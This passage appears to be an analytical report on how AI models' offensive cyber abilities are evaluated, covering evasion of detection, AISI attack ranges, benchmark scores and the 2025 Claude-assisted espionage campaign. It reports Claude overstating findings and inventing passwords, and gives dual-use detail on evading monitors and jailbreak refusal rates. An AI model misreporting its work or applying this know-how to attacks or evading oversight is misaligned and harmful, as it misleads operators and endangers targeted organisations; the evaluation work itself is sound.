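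No published AI benchmark appears to report either figure for finished exploits. An evaluator could get both by saving each successful exploit and running it unchanged, first 20 or more times on the original target and then on the versions released just before and after. When an exploit failed, the evaluator could give it back to the model and record how long it took to adapt. The time to adapt may matter more than portability. Human exploit writers value an exploit that works on many versions because rewriting it is slow and expensive, but rewriting would be much less of an obstacle for a model that could do it in an hour for a few dollars.

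## Evading detection

A reliable exploit can still expose the attacker. Suppose the malicious document from the earlier example takes over an accountant's computer every time. It has defeated the viewer's mitigations, but the firm may also have software that monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour, and staff who read the alerts. If one of them disconnects the machine within ten minutes, the attacker may gain nothing.

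Evasion means carrying out an attack without those people and tools noticing. A mitigation blocks an action whether or not anyone is watching, while a monitor usually lets the action happen and reports it. An exploit can therefore get past every mitigation and still set off an alarm. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may have no mitigation to defeat, but still has to avoid looking out of place. (A model that hides its behaviour from its own developer's monitors poses a separate problem.)

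### Google DeepMind's case for testing evasion

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argued that evaluators were concentrating on exploitation and often overlooking evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in). The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, used a standard list of seven attack stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's goal. They reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack, and looked for the stages that required the most resources from attackers. They argued that a model adds the most risk where it greatly reduces the resources needed for one of these stages, so a test should measure how much time or expertise the model saves there. Defenders could then use the results to decide which stages to protect first.

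Ten security experts at Google estimated the work needed to repeat 13 major attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. Preparing the attack tools, including exploits, averaged 36% of the total. Installing a lasting foothold averaged 3% and controlling the compromised machines 6%, yet the researchers think evasion matters most in these two stages. The estimates therefore give only modest support to the idea that evasion takes a lot of work that AI could greatly reduce. They may understate the work evasion takes, though, because attackers do some of it earlier, while they build their tools.

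Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges in operational security, which means avoiding exposure and here included hiding who was behind the attack, and on 6.25% of those in exploitation.

If each challenge belongs to only one skill group, the published percentages imply that the model solved 6 of 15 operational security challenges and 1 of 16 exploitation challenges. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. But the two groups weren't matched for difficulty, so the result doesn't show that the model was better at hiding than at exploiting. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did well on operational security because those tasks depend less on running long sequences of commands without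 a mistake.

### Irregular's evasion scores

Irregular has since run its own suite, the Atomic Challenges, on a series of OpenAI models. Irregular defines an evasion challenge as one in which the model must complete a task without alerting monitoring systems, such as the security software that companies install on each computer. The model passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of text, so each challenge must prevent the model from getting the text after the monitors detect it. A model that triggers an alert in its first minute scores the same as one that triggers it just before the end.

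| Model | Evasion | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Network attack simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 49% | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 48% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Astra report | 51% | 85% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% | 100% |

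The first row is not comparable with the rest. GPT-5 faced 36 challenges, half of them easy, and had 50 turns at each, according to its OpenAI system card. Since GPT-5.4 the suite has had 22 challenges, all medium or hard, and GPT-5.4 had up to 1,000 turns. A later model that scores 51% on the harder set has probably improved on GPT-5, though the extra turns must account for some of the improvement.

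From GPT-5.2-Codex onwards, evasion scores have stayed between 48% and 56% while exploitation scores have risen to 100%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 scored higher on evasion than on exploitation, but every model since GPT-5 has scored higher on exploitation. So getting better at writing exploits does not seem to make a model better at evasion. One possible reason is that a model can see at once whether its exploit worked but often can't tell whether anyone has noticed the intrusion.

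However, 22 challenges in three groups can support only a weak conclusion. Irregular does not publish how many of them test evasion. If seven do, a model that went from never solving one of them to always solving it would raise its average by 14 points, and the whole spread in scores since GPT-5.2-Codex would equal little more than half a challenge. The rise in exploitation from 85% to 100% between Sol and Astra would equal about one challenge, so larger benchmarks such as ExploitGym provide better evidence of that improvement.

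Sol's two evasion scores are another reason for caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gave it 56%, but the later report on Astra gave it 51%. That five-point difference is larger than the one-point difference between Sol and Astra. Sol's other two scores fell as well, so Irregular may have changed something about the test.

The averages also hide a step backwards. Sol solved all 22 challenges at least once in its first report, while Irregular credits Astra with 20. Astra averaged 100% in the other two groups, so the two challenges it never solved must have been evasion challenges. If the suite had not changed, Astra failed every attempt at two tasks that both Sol and GPT-5.5 had solved at least once. It must have averaged more than 52% on the remaining evasion challenges, and if there were seven in total, it would have averaged 73% on the other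 five. A flat average could therefore hide real progress on most evasion tasks and a specific weakness in a few.

Irregular's researchers have reached much the same conclusion about several models. The *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex says that the model's skills would carry over less well to real situations where avoiding detection is critical, and the *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex lists "evasion reasoning" among its persistent weaknesses. GPT-5.5 solved every challenge at least once, but *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still names operational security as a limit on its real-world use. That is a reasonable reading of an average evasion score near 50%, because intruders can't simply start again once defenders have spotted them. The report on Astra no longer mentions operational security as a limit, although the evasion score had hardly changed.

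### Scoring detection on a range

Short challenges test evasion for one task at a time. On a cyber range, an evaluator can measure whether an agent stays unnoticed through a whole attack, but first has to install monitoring and decide what counts as detection.

The easiest way to measure evasion is to count the alerts an attack causes. Real security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, so an alert doesn't always lead to discovery, but more alerts make discovery more likely. If a team investigates each alert with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, an attack that causes two alerts has a 90% chance of escaping notice, and one that causes 40 has a 13% chance. The count also depends on how sensitive the evaluator makes the monitors, so it means little unless the evaluator also reports how many alerts ordinary users set off on the same network. An agent that does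 nothing gets a perfect score, so the count is useful only alongside a record of what the agent achieved.

A stricter method is to stop or suspend the run when the monitors catch the agent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes an internal-range scenario that temporarily locks out an agent if it trips too many defences at once. GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking each failed all 16 attempts, so each model's true success rate is probably below about 17%. The result doesn't measure evasion alone, because the agent also had to break into a service and move to another machine. This was one of 15 scenarios, and OpenAI acknowledges that its range does not yet represent a hardened target whose defenders could disrupt the model after discovering it.

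OpenAI has also measured evasion indirectly. It ran CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications, partly because a model that succeeds consistently makes fewer failed attempts for defenders to notice. However, the benchmark scores successful exploits rather than alerts, and OpenAI has since retired it as saturated. By then, models still scored only around 50% on Irregular's direct test of evasion, so consistency at exploitation looks like a poor measure of evasion.

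Other evaluators put a defender on the network. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) uses an AI agent to defend the range and gives it a 30-minute head start. The paper measures stealth as the time between the attacker's first observable action and the defender's first sign of having detected it, and records what triggered the detection. It scores the number of machines compromised separately, which distinguishes an attacker that failed undetected from one that succeeded but was detected. But the stealth score depends on the defender's skill as well as the attacker's, so stealth scores from studies with different defenders can't be compared directly.

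*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares how well an attacking agent does on the same network with and without AI defenders, which use several strategies of increasing sophistication. This shows how much the defence as a whole hinders the attacker, but it is less informative about evasion, since a defender can also stop an attack by closing off a route without noticing the attacker.

Human defenders would be the most realistic, but they are expensive and vary in skill. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) included five people with experience of analysing logs. They used an alert dashboard and a web form with a fixed set of responses to defend against an automated attacker, while simulated users generated ordinary activity. The study mainly measured how well automated defenders performed, with the five people as a small comparison, so it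 does not measure how well a frontier model evades people. An evaluator could measure that by using the same arrangement with more people and a frontier model as the attacker.

The best-known results on whole attacks come from tests that don't put models under pressure to avoid detection. AISI has added anti-virus software to every machine in one of its newer ranges, but according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, it still limits its conclusions to small networks with weak security, such as those with no active defences and minimal monitoring. FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, does not score detection either, so Astra's 86 solved challenges might include attacks that any competent security team would have caught. Irregular lists "detection pressure" as a possible extension, which would require a model to reach its objective without triggering specified logs, alerts or other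 monitoring signals.

### Reaching the goal noisily

An agent might break into a simulated company and copy a secret file after three hours, setting off its first alert ten minutes in and 40 alerts in total. Its result would depend on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count only whether the agent got the file | Success |
| End the run at the first alert | Failure after 10 minutes |
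| A defender cuts off the agent one hour after the first alert | Failure after 70 minutes |
| A defender cuts off the agent four hours after the first alert | Success |

The monitors reported the agent almost at once under all of these rules, so it never evaded detection. It still completed the attack under two of them, since a fast enough attacker can succeed without stealth. Combining detection and attack completion into one score would either hide a successful theft or credit the agent with stealth it never showed.

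How much an attacker needs to avoid triggering alerts depends on their goal. A criminal who encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom will reveal the attack anyway, and only needs to finish before someone intervenes. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year fails if anyone investigates the first alert. A test run in which a model succeeds but triggers alerts is therefore strong evidence that it could help with ransomware, but weak evidence that it could help with long-term spying.

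Evaluators could cover both cases by recording the time of every alert and letting the run continue. They could then calculate what share of runs would have reached the goal before a defender with any given response time stepped in. The run above would count as a success against any defender who takes longer than 170 minutes to respond to the first alert.

That calculation is fair only if the evaluator has told the agent that monitors are present and that it must avoid them. On a range where noise has no consequences, an agent has no reason to be quiet, and 40 alerts may reflect its instructions rather than its limited ability. A live defender could also change the result, because the agent might notice the response and adapt, or the defender might panic and shut down more of the network than the attack had reached.

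## Carrying out a whole attack on a network

An intruder who takes over the accountant's computer and stays unnoticed still has to reach the machine that holds the accounts. This means working out how the network is connected, finding a password or a weakness that leads further in, and trying something else when that fails. A campaign is an attack like this, in which the attacker plans a route to one goal, carries out many connected steps and recovers when one goes wrong.

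A model that is good at each step of an attack may still fail to complete the whole attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time, it will get through all 32 only 19% of the time. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, it will finish 92% of the time. The odds vary between real steps, and on a real network a failed step may lock an account or alert somebody, but success still depends heavily on recovering from failures. The model also has to keep track, perhaps for many hours, of what it has tried and what it learned from each attempt.

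A campaign does not need a new exploit. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). A model with a poor score on ExploitGym might therefore still be able to steal from a poorly secured company. A model that writes excellent exploits also might not get past the first few machines in a network.

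### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built two ranges to measure this. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Experts placed the vulnerabilities in both ranges in sequence, so a route to the goal always exists.

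*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Newer models completed more steps with the same amount of computing. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8.

Larger token budgets also helped, and each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular skill to get this benefit.

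Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, roughly six more than with 10 million. Such a run cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the same trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 400 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps, at a cost of more than $30,000 a run. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be reliable, but it gives some idea of how much a better model helps, because Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6 came out, completed all 32 steps in some of its runs with 100 million tokens.

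| Model on The Last Ones | Token budget | Average steps (of 32) | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |

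The GPT-5.5 figure is AISI's later one. The first was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The two Mythos Preview rows show the same model at different stages of its development. Ten runs is a small sample, so two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real. AISI points out that ability can jump notably without a new model release. A developer that tests an early version and then continues training it could release a model more capable than the test results suggest.

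The most recent models in the original study averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview could not finish the range. AISI reports that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 failed in the same part. These two failures don't show how well the models could attack industrial equipment, because the models had trouble reaching it.

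### Average steps and finished attacks

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs and took over the network in three of them. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven averaged about 18 each. Ten runs that each stopped at step 22 would have produced the same average without ever taking over the network.

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. When Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only about two steps further, so most of its six-step lead came from the three runs that completed the attack. The averages alone suggest that Mythos Preview is moderately better. A company whose network resembled The Last Ones would care much more that Mythos Preview could take over the network, which Opus 4.6 failed to do in ten attempts.

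The steps are also unequal. In the original study, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. By the researchers' estimate, those steps represented about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need, or 43%. The last ten steps would therefore take a person about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the earlier ones, and an average number of steps makes a model look closer to the end than it is. (AISI now estimates 20 hours for the whole range, so the human times are themselves uncertain.)

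Averages are still useful for comparing weaker models. If evaluators had counted only completions, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero, and the scores would have shown no improvement. Partial progress can also do harm. An attacker halfway through a network may already have found something worth stealing, and an unfinished attack may help the next intruder. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using the progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Evaluators can report both figures without extra work, as AISI did for Mythos Preview in April.

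Neither figure shows why a run stopped. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says a stall like this could mean the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. An evaluator could test which by giving the stalled agent whatever the missing step would have yielded, such as a password, and letting it continue. If it then completed another ten steps, the problem was probably that one step. This would bring a range closer to measuring exploit writing and planning separately.

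### The pace of improvement

AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving come from a different set of tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates self-contained hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend.

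The estimate seems fairly robust for the models before those two. If any one of them is left out, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR, a non-profit research group, estimates 4.2 months for software engineering tasks. The method can't reliably measure the most capable models, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI already lowers scores by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length.

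These tasks test skills such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does, and they don't require moving through a network. AISI left its ranges out of the doubling-time calculation because it had only two. The doubling time therefore estimates progress on the parts of an attack, and models' ability to carry out whole attacks may be improving faster or more slowly.

### Irregular's and OpenAI's scenarios

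Irregular tests models on individual steps of an attack and on whole attacks. Its CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, adapting its plan and recovering from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If the scenarios count equally, it averaged about 66% on those nine, so it often failed at attacks it could complete.

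One of the two models was more than twice as likely as the other to complete a whole attack, but an evaluator who ran only Irregular's single network-attack tasks would have seen little difference, because Sol scored 94% on them and Astra 100%. The scenarios may contain harder individual steps than the short tasks do, so planning and recovery may not fully explain the gap in completing whole attacks. But Astra's perfect score on the short tasks clearly did not mean that it could combine such steps reliably.

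OpenAI used its own ranges to test whether earlier models could carry out an operation from start to finish in an emulated network. OwnYourAI lists combined pass rates of 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the range had 15 scenarios throughout, as it did for GPT-5.4 Thinking, these rates would correspond to nine, eight and twelve scenarios. The drop from 60% to 53% would then be a difference of one scenario, and the rise to 80% a difference of four.

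### A network with no planted route

By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Meanwhile, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

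The designers planted no route to the goal, unlike in AISI's earlier ranges. The network has three separately administered parts, for the company's offices, its system managers and its researchers. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on the machines. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login. Its only instruction is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

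AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. Sol failed in every run. Given its 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is unlikely to be below about 78%.

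| Model | Finished | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with five months of human work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those five months building the test. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on this range.

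Nobody had planted a route through Zero Energy, so Sol's failures alone might have meant only that no route existed. The Astra models showed that there was at least one, which means Sol missed it, although AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol had performed best on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, but that score was a poor guide to Zero Energy, which was better defended and where all of Sol's attempts failed.

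How the two Astra models worked may explain part of the difference. AISI says that they formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges. An attack can succeed without new techniques while the network has easy weaknesses, but on a better-run network those run out and the attacker needs skills closer to exploit writing. Success on Zero Energy therefore required research ability in addition to the planning and persistence that mostly explain success on a weak range.

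AISI lists many limits. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest public summary of them:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One group of Windows defences was off because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
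- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment.

The last of these could make a real attack easier or harder, because a real company's network usually has more ways in but also more to search. The missing Windows defences matter more, because without them Zero Energy was not strictly a hardened target. This may be why the result seems to conflict with Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators used "hardened" to mean different things.

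When setting up the network, AISI also mistakenly gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended, so the agents did not first have to break into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as similar to starting with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a well-designed network, but weak evidence that they can get into one. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

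Other limits mean the result may understate what the models can do. AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so nobody can yet say how Anthropic's or Google's compare.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

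The best-documented case of real attackers using a model in a campaign shows how much their situation differs from a range. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

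Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. They also approved the important decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

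That percentage describes how the work was divided, not what the model could have done alone, and it leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

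AISI's results from the same period fit that description. No model released by September 2025 could finish The Last Ones without help, even though that network had no defenders. The few successful intrusions presumably depended on the people involved, or on networks that were easier to get through than AISI's.

According to Anthropic, the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software and put its own effort into connecting the tools. The campaign therefore provides evidence about using a model to coordinate an attack, but little about whether that model could write an exploit for a hardened target.

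Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A range can easily miss this problem if its grader checks only whether the agent reached the goal, because false claims along the way waste the agent's time but don't lower its score. Evaluators could count these claims in the transcripts to show how much supervision a human attacker would need to provide.

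Security specialists disagreed about how much the report established. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the output was.

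Others doubted the central claim. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models "that nobody else can". Later range results make it much more plausible that a model can do such work, but they come from stronger models with their safeguards off, so they do not establish what happened in 2025.

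Easterly's objection is the most damaging to the 80–90% figure. Only Anthropic had the logs, and it made the estimate without publishing a method that others could apply. The broader account is more credible, partly because it includes details that make the model look less capable, such as the invented passwords. Readers can reasonably accept that Claude did most of the routine work in a real campaign and treat the percentage as a rough guess.

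The human labour behind that campaign may also be getting easier to replace. In November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the lower cost of such attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. In 2025 the group had to build its own framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the job, but a year later an attacker could start with an existing one.

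## What makes test results unreliable

On any of these tests, a model scores too high if it has already seen the answer or cheats, and too low if it runs out of time, works in a harness that doesn't suit it, or refuses the task. Some of these errors are large enough to change which model ranks higher.

### Flaws the model may already know

GPT-6 Astra exploited all 41 ExploitBench flaws, but all of them were already public, some since 2024. In one task, Astra used a V8 flaw it remembered instead of the assigned one. This shows that the model retains usable knowledge of public flaws, but one case isn't enough to determine how many of its other exploits depended on that knowledge.

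Lee and Brumley argue that their grader does not reward memorization. Its three rounds use different memory layouts, so an address copied from a write-up will not work in every round. In the transcripts, they saw models recall general techniques for a type of flaw, much as a human specialist would, rather than reproduce known code. But a model could still pass by reproducing a well-made public exploit from memory, because such an exploit computes the addresses each time it runs. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled this out.

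OpenAI tried to address this problem by testing the models on 20 newer V8 flaws, which probably became public too late for Astra to have learned much about them in training. But 20 flaws are too few to give precise scores. The margin of error on Astra's 39.0% is about 20 percentage points each way if a model usually succeeds on nearly all of its attempts at a given flaw or fails on nearly all of them. Astra's lead over Sol is more certain because both models were tested on the same flaws.

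According to OpenAI, Astra also found two zero-days during this test and used them in an exploit. It could not have learned those from a write-up, so they are good evidence of real ability. But because Astra found them itself, a test designed to measure exploit writing also partly measured discovery.

The new test is also harder, so Astra's lower score on it does not measure contamination. An evaluator could check for contamination by comparing two models whose training data end at different dates, say January and June. Only the second model's training data could include reports of a flaw disclosed in March. If its lead over the first is much larger on flaws from March than on flaws from August, contamination is the likely reason, because harder flaws would lower both models' scores.

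New tests also become less useful over time. The 20 flaws are now public, and later models may train on the write-ups. OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, a recent benchmark in which the model must work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, so the benchmark is already nearly saturated.

ExploitGym is partly protected against memorization because most of its flaws have no public exploit. The exceptions include Linux flaws from Google's kernelCTF programme, which come with working exploits and detailed explanations. Wang and colleagues removed the exploitation details from the descriptions they gave the models and told the AI judge to reject any run that reproduced a known exploit. A judge can easily spot a model downloading an exploit but may not notice when a model writes the same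 exploit from memory.

### Limits on turns and time

Sol's score on the new V8 flaws doubled when fewer of its runs hit a limit, a bigger change than many of the differences developers report between successive models. Every evaluator has to stop a run at some point, and the choice of limit favours some models over others.

Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns and set no limit on time or spending. A spending limit would penalise models with higher prices, and a time limit would penalise models whose provider was slow that day. They point out that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models took about eight times as many turns as others.

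That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the model with the fewest turns, Claude Opus 4.7, usually gave up long before the two hours were over. Dividing each model's average number of calls by its average time gives speeds from about 2.1 calls a minute for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5, a difference of a factor of about 2.6. Turn limits are also biased, because some models write roughly three times as much per turn as others and so do more thinking in the same 300 turns.

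Wang and colleagues tested the effect of time by giving two models six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks within 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, and its total had not levelled off by the end. A two-hour limit would therefore underestimate Mythos Preview while barely affecting Opus 4.6's score.

The size of the error can be estimated from the published overlaps between models. All seven models together solved 190 tasks in two hours, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. Nearly all of the 49 extra tasks must have come from Mythos Preview. It may have solved some of them because it had another try, rather than because it had more time.

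GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks, compared with 24% for Mythos Preview, but nobody tested it with a six-hour limit. The two-hour limit may have lowered its score of 120 by at least as much as it lowered Mythos Preview's 157, so the gap between the two models may not hold at six hours.

ExploitBench's turn limit probably affected Mythos Preview too. In the 41 runs where the model got a primitive outside V8's sandbox, it took an average of 206 turns to do so, with a standard deviation of 67, so some of those runs must have had few turns left to finish the exploit. Lee and Brumley think ability, not the turn limit, held the models back. That is convincing for the weaker models, which stalled early, but less so for Mythos Preview, and Sol's later result counts against their view.

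A budget of 600 turns might well have produced more exploits. They say that each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, which would make a larger budget nearly useless. But in their own description of a typical success, Mythos Preview could read and write memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200, only two or three times as many.

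The best remedy is to publish how the number of successes grows with effort, as Wang and colleagues did. The limit hardly matters once the curve has flattened, but a score taken while it is still rising is only a minimum. OpenAI removed the time limit when it ran Astra and Sol on ExploitGym, and reports that this made little difference because both models work quickly.

### The harness

Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench in three arms to measure the effect of the harness. In the main arm, every model worked in the same simple harness. In the second, the harness also prompted the model to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to concentrate on what it could still achieve once it had used three-quarters of its turns, and to continue if it tried to stop early. The third arm tested only GPT-5.5, in its developer's own harness. There were 2,337 runs in total.

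The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model built a primitive inside V8's sandbox (tier 3).

| Model | Without coaching | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching but far behind with it. A developer who had seen only one of these results would have drawn a wrong, or at least very incomplete, conclusion about which model was more capable.

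Gemini's fall probably doesn't reflect worse exploit writing, though. Runs ended early when the connection to Google's service failed, which happened about three times as often with coaching. Gemini also dropped from 40 flaws to 29 at the easiest level, where the model only has to run the patched code. It could do this for 40 flaws without coaching, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the drop.

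With coaching, Mythos Preview got a primitive outside the sandbox on six more flaws but completed two fewer exploits. Being told to focus on what was still achievable may have discouraged it from attempting the last steps, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 20 flaws, nearly as many as with coaching, and each run cost about $10, compared with $51 on the simple harness. An estimate of an attacker's costs based on the simple harness would therefore have been about five times too high.

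Using the same harness for every model makes comparisons fairer, but the best result from any reasonable harness is more useful for decisions about risk, because attackers will use whatever works best. ExploitGym pairs most models with their developers' harnesses, so its scores are closer to what an attacker could get, but readers can't tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the harness.

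### Refusals and disabled safeguards

The version of Astra that OpenAI released in September 2026 refuses to write even proofs of concept for most users, so testing it with the safeguards on would reveal little about its ability. That ability still matters, because somebody might get past the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance and Sol refused 59%. (OpenAI's other safeguards might have stopped some of the rest.)

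The remaining refusals in the ExploitGym study, 36 by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1, hardly affected the results. GPT-5.4 solved about 6% of the tasks it attempted, and at that rate it would have solved about two of the 36 it refused.

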